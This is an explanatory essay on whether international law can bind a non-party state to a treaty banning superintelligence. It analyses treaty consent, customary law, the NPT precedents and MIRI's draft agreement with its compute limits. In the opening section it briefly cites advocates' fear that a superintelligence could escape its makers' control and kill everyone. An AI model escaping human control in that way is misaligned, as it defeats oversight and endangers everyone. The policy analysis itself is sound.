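# Can international law impose an AI prohibition on states that never agreed to it?

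## Why does a holdout state pose a legal problem for an AI prohibition?

A number of researchers and campaigners want governments to agree to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which is AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would also limit the computing power and research that lead to it. Such agreements are usually treaties, and a treaty binds the states that consent to it. A state outside the treaty is a holdout, which lawyers call a third state or non-party. If a holdout with enough computer chips continued the development that the others had given up, the states inside the prohibition would want to bind it, press it or stop it, and they would need a legal ground for any of these.

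### Why advocates want every country inside

Advocates of a prohibition fear that a superintelligence could escape its makers' control and kill everyone, not only people in the country that took the risk. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for a prohibition. It was published in November 2025 by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of this outcome. The plan estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a joint American and Chinese halt without enforcement elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. These figures are rough, but whatever the exact timing, a partial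 halt lasts only until the most determined outsider catches up.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons has survived even though four states outside it have the bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined and left. Scher and colleagues think a prohibition on superintelligence would fail if even one state outside it built one, because they rate the danger as comparable to a mass thermonuclear exchange. Anyone who thinks the risk is far lower will see less reason to pursue an unwilling state. The legal problem remains either way, because the law of treaties requires consent even when the stakes are high.

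A holdout state that kept researching better algorithms and published the results would also gradually weaken the prohibition's limits in the states that had accepted them, besides ignoring those limits itself. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability by about a factor of three each year, according to research that Scher and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model that takes a large data centre today would need roughly an eightieth of the computation in four years.

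Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who advocate a ban, doubt that holdouts would be a lasting problem. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that no government would race towards its own death once it understood the danger, and they point out that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. But North Korea did build those weapons, in defiance of a treaty it had once joined, and with superintelligence they fear the building itself. They also concede that a leader who saw a 95 per cent chance of wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of extinction might try to build it. To stop such a leader, they would rely on monitoring, pressure and, if need be, military force.

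As of November 2026, no state appears to have adopted an AI prohibition or proposed one for negotiation. Campaigners were still calling for one that year, including Persuasion in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* and Miotti (2026) in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*. Governments have preferred milder steps. In September 2026, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. According to the same office's Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries had joined at launch.

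The statement's signatories want mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, and possibly a UN institution to set standards and enable verification. The Hindustan Times article *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the statement creates no binding rules and that the launch list included neither the United States nor China. The signatories also don't ask anyone to slow or pause AI development, according to *AI*, from the Greek news site enikos.gr. On 9 November, governments and AI companies went a little further and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and share warnings of serious incidents, according to Teige (2026) in *Finland’s AI Safety Push*. The White House rejects any global scheme of control, according to the Anews article *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026).

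Some campaigners are not waiting for a treaty. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, wants each country to license AI developers, halt the most dangerous work and shut non-compliant companies out of its market. A state can do most of that at home without other states' agreement. But a company that doesn't need that market, or a foreign government with its own project, could carry on.

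### The MIRI draft

MIRI's team drafted a full agreement with commentary. Its parties form a coalition under an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China and acts only when both agree. A technical body under the Council tracks chips, checks how their owners use them and proposes changes to the limits. Amendments take effect once the Council reaches consensus, so the other parties have no vote on them.

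A related version on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a fifteen-member council with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and lets any party block an amendment. Its drafters admit that they are "not well-versed in international law". Under the two-member design, by contrast, Washington and Beijing could amend the rules without the other parties' consent, so a government could refuse to join even if it did not want superintelligence.

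The draft's core limits apply to training runs, the computations that set a model's internal parameters, and are measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a party must report the run in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. The ceiling for further training of models that existed when the agreement began is 10^23 FLOP. These limits are low. By the estimates that Scher and colleagues use, training the 2025 models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

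Inspectors cannot watch every computer, so the draft also limits hardware. No one in a party's territory may keep a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) A hidden cluster of sixteen H100s, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where the monitored range begins, and two years to reach 10^24, where the banned range begins. Scher and colleagues present all these figures as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

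Several articles deal with countries that stay outside:

- Under Article I, only parties may own or operate AI chips and chip factories that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Non-parties go without "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth".
- Article VI turns this into a trade rule. Parties start from a presumption of denial when anyone wants to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to a non-party, and even other advanced chips need the technical body's authorisation. Non-parties may still rent monitored chips inside party states, although the commentary leaves room to end that too.
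- Article I also obliges each party to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other parties to dissuade and prevent superintelligence development in non-party states. Article XII, on "Protective Actions", extends those measures as far as military strikes.
- Article X encourages parties, without obliging them, to help detect dangerous AI work in non-party countries.
- Article XV lets a party leave on twelve months' notice, but during that year it must give up or disable its large clusters, and after leaving it remains exposed to Protective Actions.

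Nearly all of these provisions regulate what the parties must withhold, must tolerate and may do. The claim that only parties may own certain chips reads instead as a rule for the whole world, and it is the provision with the weakest legal force against a government that never signed.

### State H

State H is an imaginary UN member that never joined the prohibition. Its government thinks the danger is overstated and wants the economic gains. It buys its chips abroad and is openly building a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents, 625 times the draft's limit for unmonitored hardware. At the 2025 price, the chips alone would cost a little over $300 million. Under the earlier assumptions about speed, the finished cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in about 17 minutes and 10^24 in about 28 hours.

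Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data centre of this size, so the example assumes that other states know what State H is doing. State H has not attacked anyone, and it has not broken any promise about AI because it never made one.

Suppose State H's government adds that the cluster is for medicine and commercial chatbots. Under Article II of the draft treaty, training beyond the limits without authorisation counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer says about its purpose. That presumption would settle the matter between parties, but State H never accepted it. In any argument outside the treaty, the coalition would have to present evidence of the danger.

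### Consent and the sources of law

A holdout state's lawyers would probably begin with Article 2(1) of the UN Charter, which makes the sovereign equality of members a founding principle. Being larger, richer or part of a majority does not give a state legal authority over another. There is no world legislature, and UN General Assembly resolutions are recommendations except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs. This would be true even of a resolution against superintelligence that passed by 192 votes to one.

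The usual starting point for identifying a binding rule is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, which lists what the judges apply when they decide a case. Treaties come first, and states consent to them explicitly. Next is customary international law, the unwritten rules that form when states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Custom can bind a state that never signed anything, so lawyers disagree about how far it rests on consent. General principles of law, such as good faith, come third. They may help a court interpret a duty but are far too broad to set a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. Court decisions and scholarly writings only help identify the rules. An ICJ judgment binds the states in that case, and the court can hear a case against a state only if that state has accepted its jurisdiction in some form.

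Article 38 does not mention decisions of the UN Security Council. Those decisions are binding because every UN member agrees to carry them out under a treaty, the Charter. State H gave that consent when it joined the UN, perhaps decades before anyone proposed an AI prohibition. So State H may never have agreed to the AI treaty but still have made a broader commitment that covers the same cluster.

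If none of these sources contains a rule about the cluster, State H would cite the Lotus case. In August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. France argued that Turkey needed a rule permitting it to do so. In 1927 the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, disagreed and looked for a rule forbidding the prosecution. "Restrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed", the judges wrote, and they found no such restriction. The Lotus presumption, that a state may do whatever international law does not prohibit, comes from this case. On that view, State H needs no permission for its cluster, and the coalition has to identify a rule prohibiting it.

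State H may find more support in a later case, *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), in which the ICJ held that no rules limit a sovereign state's level of armaments except those it has accepted, by treaty or otherwise. If a state may build up an army without its neighbours' permission, it seems easier to argue that it may build a data centre, which is not a weapon in any ordinary sense.

The Lotus presumption, that states may do whatever international law does not forbid, has had critics from the start. The judges split six to six, and the president's casting vote decided the case. The dispute was about criminal jurisdiction after a ship collision, and states later reversed the result for such collisions by treaty. In 1996, when the General Assembly asked the ICJ about nuclear weapons, the court could not say definitively whether their use would be lawful or unlawful for a state whose survival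 was at stake. If the absence of a prohibition simply meant permission, the court should have been able to answer. Its president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, warned against reading that uncertainty as permission and treated the Lotus approach as a product of its time. Judge Bruno Simma made a related criticism in 2010, when the court gave its opinion on Kosovo's declaration of independence. He argued that the law may merely tolerate an act it does not forbid, without granting a right to it. If State H claims that sovereignty leaves it free to take a risk, its neighbours can also reply that they are sovereign too and did not agree to bear that risk.

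The presumption is probably best understood as a burden of argument. It favors State H unless the coalition can point to a rule to the contrary. The coalition can meet that burden, and the rule doesn't have to mention AI if it is broad enough to cover the danger.

The Lotus judgment also held that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. A coalition that wanted to send inspectors into the data centre, or engineers to switch it off, would therefore also have to show that a rule allowed it to do so. This passage may protect State H more firmly than the judgment's more famous one.

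### What "impose" can mean

Imposing a prohibition on State H could mean placing it under a legal duty, penalizing it or physically obstructing it. Treaty proposals tend to conflate the three, but the law treats them very differently.

State H would act unlawfully by switching on the cluster only if it had a legal duty not to. To establish that duty, the coalition needs a source of law that applies to State H: a treaty it joined, a customary rule, an existing general duty to prevent harm, or a binding decision of the Security Council. The duty would be useful even if nobody could enforce it, because a breach changes what other states may lawfully do in response.

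A party to the prohibition can sometimes put pressure on State H without showing that State H has a duty to stop the prohibited work. For example, it can refuse to sell chips to State H if no agreement obliges it to sell them. Lawyers call such an unfriendly but lawful act retorsion, and it requires no wrongdoing by the target. If the party has promised State H open trade, it needs an exception in the trade agreement, or it must justify its refusal as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that the law excuses because it responds to another state's prior breach. The countermeasure argument fails if State H has no duty to stop, because continuing is then not a breach.

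Physically stopping State H, whether by seizing a shipment or by sabotaging or bombing the cluster, needs a separate legal ground. State H could consent, but that is unlikely. The recognised grounds for using force are Security Council authorisation and self-defence against an armed attack. Proof that State H had broken a rule would not be enough, because the Charter's ban on force has no general exception for punishing lawbreakers. The Security Council, however, can act against a threat to the peace without finding that anyone has broken the law.

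Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence to bring in nearly every state, with sanctions for reluctant states and disruption as the last resort. Two great powers may well behave this way, but the coalition would need a source outside its own agreement for legal authority over State H.

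## Can a treaty bind a state that has not joined it?

A treaty cannot by itself bind State H, however many governments sign it. Diplomats wrote this old rule into the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no duties or rights for a state outside it unless that state consents. The Convention had 119 parties in May 2026, not including the United States, France or India. But courts and governments accept Article 34's rule as customary law, so State H could rely on it even if it has not joined the Convention.

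The International Law Commission, the body of lawyers that drafted the Convention for the UN, called the rule "one of the bulwarks of the independence and equality of States". The rule applies no matter how many states have joined the treaty. In a 1929 case about the River Oder, the Permanent Court of International Justice refused to apply a general convention on navigable waterways to Poland because Poland had not ratified it.

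### Duties, rights and custom

Under Article 35, State H would owe a duty from the AI treaty if the parties meant a provision to create that duty and State H expressly accepted it in writing. The coalition therefore could not infer acceptance from a friendly speech, or from a few years in which State H happened to stay below the limits. Governments added the words "in writing" to the Commission's draft before they adopted the Convention. The commentary to the *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) explains that an outsider who accepts a duty in this way is bound by a collateral agreement with the parties. If State H wrote to the coalition accepting the 10^24 FLOP ceiling but refusing inspectors, it would be bound only by the ceiling.

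A government can also bind itself by a public promise. In 1974 the ICJ held France to its leaders' statements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But that ruling depended on France's intention to be bound, and State H has announced that it does not intend to be bound.

Article 36 has a looser rule for rights. If the parties intend to give a right to a state outside the treaty, that state is presumed to agree unless it indicates otherwise. The Commission's members disagreed about whether the treaty creates the right at once or only offers it, so they worded the article to fit both views. They thought the result would nearly always be the same, since a state can turn down a right it does not want. A state that uses the right must also meet the conditions attached to it.

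The access to rented chips in MIRI's draft might be such a right. If so, State H could claim it just by renting chips, but it would have to accept the monitoring. The access is probably only a benefit, though, because the parties keep the option of ending it.

Under Article 37, once State H had accepted a duty, neither it nor the treaty's parties could change or cancel that duty without the other's consent, unless they had agreed otherwise. State H could not drop the ceiling it had accepted, and Washington and Beijing could not lower that ceiling for State H by amending the treaty among the parties. A right is easier to take away, because the parties may revoke it unless the evidence shows that they meant to require the outsider's consent.

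Under Article 38, a treaty rule may become binding on states outside the treaty as customary law. The Commission gave the Hague Conventions on land warfare and the neutralisation of Switzerland as examples. It insisted that even then the outside states are bound by the custom, and the treaty itself has no legal effect on them. The coalition's signatures alone would therefore not be enough to bind states that had not joined.

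### France and the Swiss free zones

The best-known case on the rule arose from customs arrangements around Geneva. After Napoleon's defeat, the European powers arranged for France to keep its customs line back from the Swiss border in the district of Gex. A separate treaty did the same for part of Savoy, which later became French. These arrangements let Geneva trade freely with the surrounding countryside.

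In 1919 the parties to the Treaty of Versailles declared in Article 435 that these arrangements were "no longer consistent with present conditions", and left France and Switzerland to agree on new ones. Switzerland was not a party. It had accepted the article's wording in a note of 5 May 1919, but said in the same note that it was not agreeing to abolish the zones. France later argued that the article had abolished them, or at least obliged Switzerland to agree to their abolition.

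In *Free Zones of Upper Savoy and the District of Gex* (1932), the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against France on both points, and France had to move its customs line back. The judges read the article as leaving the zones in place. They added that even on the French reading, it would not bind Switzerland "except to the extent to which that country accepted it". A French note sent two weeks after the Swiss one could not widen that acceptance, because the acceptance was Switzerland's own act.

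The coalition has two arguments for giving the case less weight, but neither helps it much. The passage on consent was a second ground for a result the judges had already reached, and Switzerland was defending specific rights under older agreements, whereas State H has only its general freedom to act. However, the judges stated the rule without qualification, and the Commission later used the case to illustrate Article 35. The court also had to study the Swiss note closely to work out how much Switzerland had conceded, so if the coalition sent State H a draft for comment, State H's lawyers would want any reply to contain a plain refusal.

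### Regimes said to bind everyone

Some lawyers argue that a treaty can give a place a legal status that every state must respect, which they call an objective regime. Aust, a British treaty lawyer, describes it as a regime that certain states create for the benefit of all, and discusses it alongside the polar regions, international waterways and outer space.

The Åland Islands in the Baltic are a classic example. In 1856 Russia promised Britain and France that it would not fortify them. When Finland and Sweden disputed the islands in 1920, a committee of jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that the promise still bound whichever state held them. Sweden had never signed, but the jurists thought it could insist on compliance. Supporters of objective regimes can also cite a 1949 ICJ opinion, which held that the UN's fifty founding states had created an organisation whose legal existence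 even non-members had to acknowledge. But acknowledging that an organisation exists is much less demanding than obeying its rules, and the duty in the Åland case came from a promise by Russia, which was then the islands' sovereign.

Humphrey Waldock, who led the Commission's work on treaties, proposed an article on objective regimes in 1964. It covered treaties about a particular territory, waterway or area of sea or airspace, and required the consent of any state with authority over the place. The proposal would not have covered State H's data centre, because State H has authority over that place and has not consented.

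The Commission still left the article out and set the question aside, because it concluded that states were unlikely to accept such a provision. According to a United Nations record of the debate, one member feared that governments would read the article as approval of world government by the great powers, which had used such regimes to impose conditions on small states. A coalition whose rules only the United States and China can amend would invite the same complaint. Other members thought the usual examples needed no special doctrine, because custom and the rule on third-party rights already explained them.

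The book chapter *Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes* argues that such treaties may affect outsiders even where no customary rule has formed. The most common example is the Antarctic Treaty, in which twelve states agreed in 1959 to keep the whole continent peaceful. Chan-Tung (2020), in *Le traité sur l'Antarctique comme traité objectif*, notes that lawyers usually regard the treaty as objective, but redefines the term. On this account, the parties enforce the treaty indirectly, by taking lawful steps to persuade outsiders not to endanger it. An AI coalition could copy that approach, but it would still need a legal basis for each step. Antarctica also has no generally recognised sovereign, so its treaty is weak authority for a rule about a building in State H's territory.

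### Aggressors and states outside the UN

Article 75 of the Vienna Convention preserves obligations that an aggressor state may incur through measures taken against it in conformity with the UN Charter. The Commission agreed by majority vote to add this separate article after some governments asked how the consent rule would apply to terms imposed on an aggressor. State H has not attacked anyone, and training an AI model, however dangerous the model, does not fit the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression, which concerns armed force.

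The coalition could not fill this gap by unlawfully threatening to bomb the cluster until State H signed. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by a threat or use of force that violates the Charter. A state that joined to escape economic sanctions, however, would probably be bound. At the Vienna conference, a group of developing countries wanted Article 52 to cover economic pressure, but governments settled for a separate declaration condemning it.

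Article 2(6) of the UN Charter directs the UN to ensure that non-members act in accordance with the Charter's principles, as far as peace and security require. The jurist Hans Kelsen read it as imposing duties on non-members. Most others read it as an instruction to the UN, and explain any duty of non-members by customary law. The disagreement has little practical importance now that almost every state, including State H, is a member and has consented to the Charter. Article 2(6) also concerns the Charter's own principles, and does not give the parties to another treaty power to bind states outside it.

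### State H's companies and citizens

A treaty can still affect people from a state that never joined it. The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, can generally take a case if the accused is a citizen of a party to its treaty or if the conduct took place on a party's territory. The second condition applies even if the accused is from a state that never joined. In 2020 the court's appeal judges authorised an investigation in Afghanistan, which is a party. The investigation extended to alleged crimes by American forces, although the United States has never ratified the treaty.

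American officials have objected since 1998 that this arrangement binds their country without its consent. The court's defenders usually reply that Afghanistan could itself prosecute a foreigner for a crime committed there, and may hand that power to a court it has joined. Critics doubt that a state can hand over the power so easily when a trial would in effect judge the official policy of the foreigner's government. Even if the defenders are right, the United States has no duty under the treaty to arrest or surrender anyone.

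A state may regulate what happens on its own territory, so once a party has made the treaty's limits part of its domestic law, they apply to foreign companies operating there too. Suppose a company from State H rents a data centre in a party state and begins a training run above 10^24 FLOP. Officials could halt the run, seize the company's equipment and prosecute any staff who were in the country, all without going to an international court. The fact that State H never joined the treaty would not be a defence.

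The engineers would more likely be working remotely from State H. In 2018 ICC judges considered a crime that was similarly split between two countries, the deportation of Rohingya people from Myanmar, a non-party, into Bangladesh, a party. They held that the court had jurisdiction because part of the crime took place in Bangladesh. By the same reasoning, the party hosting the data centre could treat the training run as an offence on its territory, because the computation happens there. It could not send police into State H to arrest the engineers, and State H would have no duty under the AI treaty to extradite them. If the company had already copied the partly trained model home, closing the data centre would not remove that copy.

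In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Pearce argues that treaty designers should study the ICC because private companies are likely to do most AI development. The designers would have to adapt the ICC's approach to cover companies, since the court tries only human beings. Pearce worries most about companies that break the rules in one country and profit from the result in another, which national authorities may struggle to detect on their own. International oversight would help the parties detect such violations among themselves, but it would not give them jurisdiction over State H's own cluster, where its citizens do the work on its soil. A party could forbid its own citizens to take jobs there, because states may regulate what their nationals do abroad.

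### Arming outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has been in force since 1970 and has about 190 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and more in 1998, Pakistan tested in 1998, and Israel almost certainly has nuclear weapons but does not confirm it. None of them breached the NPT by arming. The Security Council condemned the 1998 tests and urged India and Pakistan to join the treaty, but did not accuse them of violating it.

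This is the closest precedent for State H, and it goes against the coalition. Nearly every government had accepted a treaty on a weapon that could destroy whole cities, yet three states could still lawfully stay outside it.

India had made narrower promises, however. The plutonium for its 1974 test came from a reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes. India called the test a peaceful explosion, but Canada rejected that description and ended its nuclear cooperation. The dispute was about supply terms that India had accepted, and it did not depend on the NPT.

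A chip-exporting government could use the same method with State H, which buys its chips abroad. It could require State H's government to sign a binding agreement that the chips would not be used for training runs above the limit. State H would then be bound to the exporter by that promise without joining the prohibition. India's case suggests that the exporter should define the permitted uses in numbers, since a word like "peaceful" leaves room for argument.

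### North Korea and the right to leave

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. Under Article X, a party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. In March 1993, during a dispute over inspections, North Korea gave notice. It suspended the withdrawal in June, one day before the notice period ended. In January 2003 it lifted the suspension and claimed that its withdrawal took effect the next day.

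Some governments replied that North Korea needed to give a fresh three months' notice to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which would have expired in April 2003. Others argued that a state could not escape responsibility for its violations by withdrawing. However, the treaty lets a state withdraw "if it decides" that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, which leaves much of the judgement to that state. The NPT's parties have never reached a common decision on the withdrawal and still express different views. Its status is therefore less settled than Finke (2026) suggests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* states that the UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

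By North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, it no longer mattered whether its withdrawal from the NPT took effect after one day or three months. The test breached the NPT only if the withdrawal had never been valid. The Security Council has since imposed its own ban under the UN Charter, which applies whether or not the withdrawal was valid. Withdrawal ends a state's future duties under a treaty, but the state remains responsible for earlier breaches. Under Article 43 of the Vienna Convention, it also keeps any duty that international law imposes independently of the treaty.

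A party that left an AI prohibition would be in a similar position. The main danger is that it could lawfully build up what it needs while a member and keep it after leaving. The NPT does not require a departing state to give up its reactors. MIRI's draft does require a departing state to give up its large AI clusters, during the twelve months' notice. A state that kept them would be breaking a treaty that still bound it, and other parties could hold it responsible even after it left. State H never joined, so it has no duty to give up its clusters.

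The draft's clause on Protective Actions would also continue to apply to a state after it withdraws. Parties may agree to such terms in advance, so a former party, unlike State H, can't object that it never consented. But the clause would not settle whether a strike was lawful, since states cannot simply agree to exempt themselves from the Charter's ban on force.

Finke would shorten the notice period to four months, roughly the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that parties could leave in time to stay ahead if a non-party acquired enough chips to catch up. This would protect them against State H, but it would also make it easier for a rivalry with one holdout to end the whole prohibition. A departing party with a cluster like State H's could pass 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, so an exit clause that let it keep the hardware would offer little protection once the notice period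 ended.

A party that did not want to wait would have few other lawful ways out. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets parties suspend or end a treaty after a material breach by another party, but State H cannot breach a treaty it never joined. Article 62 covers a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks a non-party with a realistic chance of overtaking the parties might qualify. That seems doubtful, because the parties must not have foreseen the change, and this treaty would already contain several articles on holdouts.

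## Could a ban on superintelligence become customary law?

If the treaty's ban also became customary law, it could bind State H without State H's agreement. For that to happen, states would have to generally comply with the ban and believe that the law required them to. Lawyers call that belief *opinio juris*, and they distinguish it from motives of convenience, courtesy or political calculation.

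The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) describe three ways in which a treaty rule can match a customary one. The treaty may write down a custom that already exists, it may settle a custom that was still emerging during negotiations, or it may lead to a new custom if states follow its rule more widely and come to accept it as law. Since no custom against superintelligence exists or is clearly emerging, the coalition would have to rely on the third way. The Commission warned that lawyers should not lightly conclude that this has happened.

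### The North Sea test

The leading case arose in the 1960s, when West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands disagreed over how to divide the North Sea floor. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted equidistance lines, on which every point is equally far from the nearest coast of each neighbour. The German coast curves inward, so two such lines would have met offshore and left West Germany a small share. A 1958 convention prescribed equidistance in some circumstances. West Germany had signed it but never ratified it, so its neighbours argued that the method had become custom and applied to West Germany anyway. The International Court of Justice (1969) rejected that argument, and its reasons are still the standard test for whether a treaty rule has become custom.

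The provision must first be "norm-creating", meaning that it could work as a general rule of law. The judges doubted that the equidistance rule met this test. The convention required states to try to agree on a boundary before using the method, made an exception for "special circumstances" whose meaning was unsettled, and let states opt out of the rule by making a reservation when they joined.

Much of MIRI's draft would face the same difficulty. The parties expect to revise the 10^24 FLOP ceiling, and training runs in the band below it need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, whom a non-party has never admitted. A plain duty not to develop superintelligence would be a better candidate for custom, but it would leave out the treaty's presumption about large training runs. State H could then accept the customary rule and still insist that its chips were for medicine and chatbots.

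The second requirement is practice that is "both extensive and virtually uniform", and it must include the states whose interests the rule specially affects. Denmark and the Netherlands cited about fifteen boundaries drawn by equidistance. The judges gave these little weight. More than half of the states concerned were or soon became parties to the convention, so they were presumably just applying it. The judges found "not a shred of evidence" that the others thought custom obliged them.

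This creates a problem for the coalition that lawyers call the Baxter paradox, after the American jurist Richard Baxter. The more states join a treaty, the fewer remain outside to show what states do when only custom governs them. If 150 governments joined the prohibition and stopped large training runs, their restraint would show that they keep their treaty promises. The International Law Commission therefore gives particular weight to how non-parties behave and how parties treat them. It would help the coalition if a non-party with a large cluster shut it down and told the UN that international law required this. Restraint is also better evidence when a government gives something up by it.

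Governments are usually free to refuse to sell chips to another state, so refusing to sell them to State H would not by itself support a customary rule. The governments would also have to say that they were refusing because State H was acting unlawfully.

The coalition's lawyers would want to quote the judges' statement in the North Sea case that "very widespread and representative participation" in a treaty might be enough by itself to create custom, even after a short time, if the specially affected states took part. The judges did not have to decide the point, because too few states had joined the seabed convention. The International Law Commission is more cautious and holds that a treaty cannot create custom by itself, however many parties it has. The NPT supports the cautious view, since few lawyers claim that it has created a custom forbidding India, Pakistan and Israel to have nuclear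 weapons.

### Whose practice counts

Specially affected states are those most involved in an activity or most likely to feel the effects of a rule about it. For rules on navigation, the Commission gives coastal states and the states where ships are registered as examples. It adds that the term does not refer to a state's power.

For superintelligence, lawyers could argue over which states belong in this group. The United States and China obviously do, and so do countries that make essential chips or equipment, such as South Korea and the Netherlands. But if a superintelligence could kill everyone, a Pacific island with no data centres is as exposed as California. That gives the island's government a good claim to a voice, but its restraint is still not persuasive evidence of custom, because the Commission looks for states that had an opportunity to apply the alleged rule, and the island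 could not have built a superintelligence anyway. The same objection applies to the fact that no country has built one so far. In the North Sea case, the judges repeated a point from the *Lotus* judgment, that abstaining from an act creates custom only if states abstain because they feel obliged to.

The coalition would not need every state, because a custom can exist despite some inconsistency. A breach can even support a rule if the state responsible denies the facts or claims an exception. But State H builds openly and claims a right to build, which counts as contrary practice. If it were the only capable state to do so, a court could probably still find that a custom existed.

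Even then, State H might not be bound, because the persistent objector rule exempts a state that objected while a custom was forming, for as long as it keeps objecting. In 1951 the ICJ found that there was no general rule that a bay belonged wholly to the coastal state only if its mouth was at most ten miles wide. The court added that such a rule would not have applied to Norway anyway, because Norway had always opposed it.

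The International Law Commission sets strict conditions for such an objection. The state must object clearly, make its objection known to other governments, and repeat it whenever silence would suggest that it had given up. It must also prove that it did all this. State H could meet these conditions fairly easily by sending a letter to the UN now and restating its objection at each relevant vote. If it waited until the custom had formed, it would be too late.

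Some scholars doubt that the persistent objector rule has much support in practice, since objectors tend to give way. The United States long insisted that coastal states could claim only three miles of territorial sea, but in 1988 it claimed twelve. Most governments nonetheless accept the rule. So the coalition may be able to create a custom over State H's objection, but the custom would bind every state except State H. The coalition would have a better chance of binding a holdout that had not objected.

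### Nuclear weapons

Campaigners against nuclear weapons have spent decades trying to establish a customary ban. When the General Assembly asked whether using the weapons was lawful, the International Court of Justice (1996) looked first at treaties. It found that states had outlawed biological and chemical weapons through dedicated conventions, but had no equivalent for nuclear weapons. Many narrower treaties restricted testing, where states could deploy nuclear weapons, and who could acquire them. Governments that favoured a ban saw these treaties as signs of an emerging general rule. Their opponents replied that the NPT accepts that five states have nuclear weapons, which would make little sense if using them were always illegal.

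Lawyers could have the same argument about an AI treaty. One side could cite a ceiling on training runs as evidence that states increasingly believe the law forbids superintelligence. State H could answer that states negotiate such ceilings because no general rule exists, and that anything the parties license cannot be inherently unlawful.

The International Court of Justice then considered custom. No state had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and supporters of a ban argued that this showed states believed they had a legal duty not to (*opinio juris*). States that relied on nuclear deterrence said they had not faced circumstances that justified use. The judges found governments too deeply divided to infer any such belief. The General Assembly had declared nuclear weapons illegal in a series of resolutions, but many states had voted against them or abstained. The court described a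 tension between the "nascent *opinio juris*" and the "still strong adherence to the practice of deterrence".

Fifty years without nuclear war did not produce a customary ban on using nuclear weapons, so a few years without superintelligence will not produce a customary ban on building it. The question in 1996 was also about use, and State H is more like a government that possesses a weapon and says it will never fire it.

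Campaigners next tried a treaty. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its parties from developing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It came into force in January 2021 and has more than seventy parties. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part in the negotiations. On the day of the vote, the United States, Britain and France declared that they would never join and would not accept any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law. China and Russia joined them in a similar statement in October 2018.

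Statements like these can stop a custom from forming, and can preserve the objectors' exemption if it forms anyway. The first effect is probably more important here. Nine nuclear-armed states and some thirty allies who rely on their protection amount to a great deal of contrary practice, even if no state's practice gets extra weight. Supporters of the treaty can fairly argue against giving the armed states extra weight, since possessing a weapon should not give a state more say over whether it is legal, and countries where others tested their bombs, such as Kazakhstan and the Marshall Islands, are specially affected too.

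The AI coalition could have one large advantage over the nuclear campaigners, because under MIRI's plan the United States and China, two of the states best able to build superintelligence, would be among the first to give it up. If smaller countries started the treaty while those two objected from outside, it would probably have no more effect on customary law than the nuclear ban treaty has had.

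The ban on chemical weapons shows how a prohibition can become customary law. In 1995 appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia concluded that states had come to regard chemical weapons as illegal even in civil wars, which the older treaties had not clearly covered. The judges relied on the international reaction to Iraq's reported gassing of Kurdish civilians in 1988. Several governments condemned the attack as unlawful, and Iraq denied the charge without claiming any right to use gas. When a state denies breaking a rule instead of claiming a right to do so, its conduct doesn't count much against the rule.

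### What governments have said about AI

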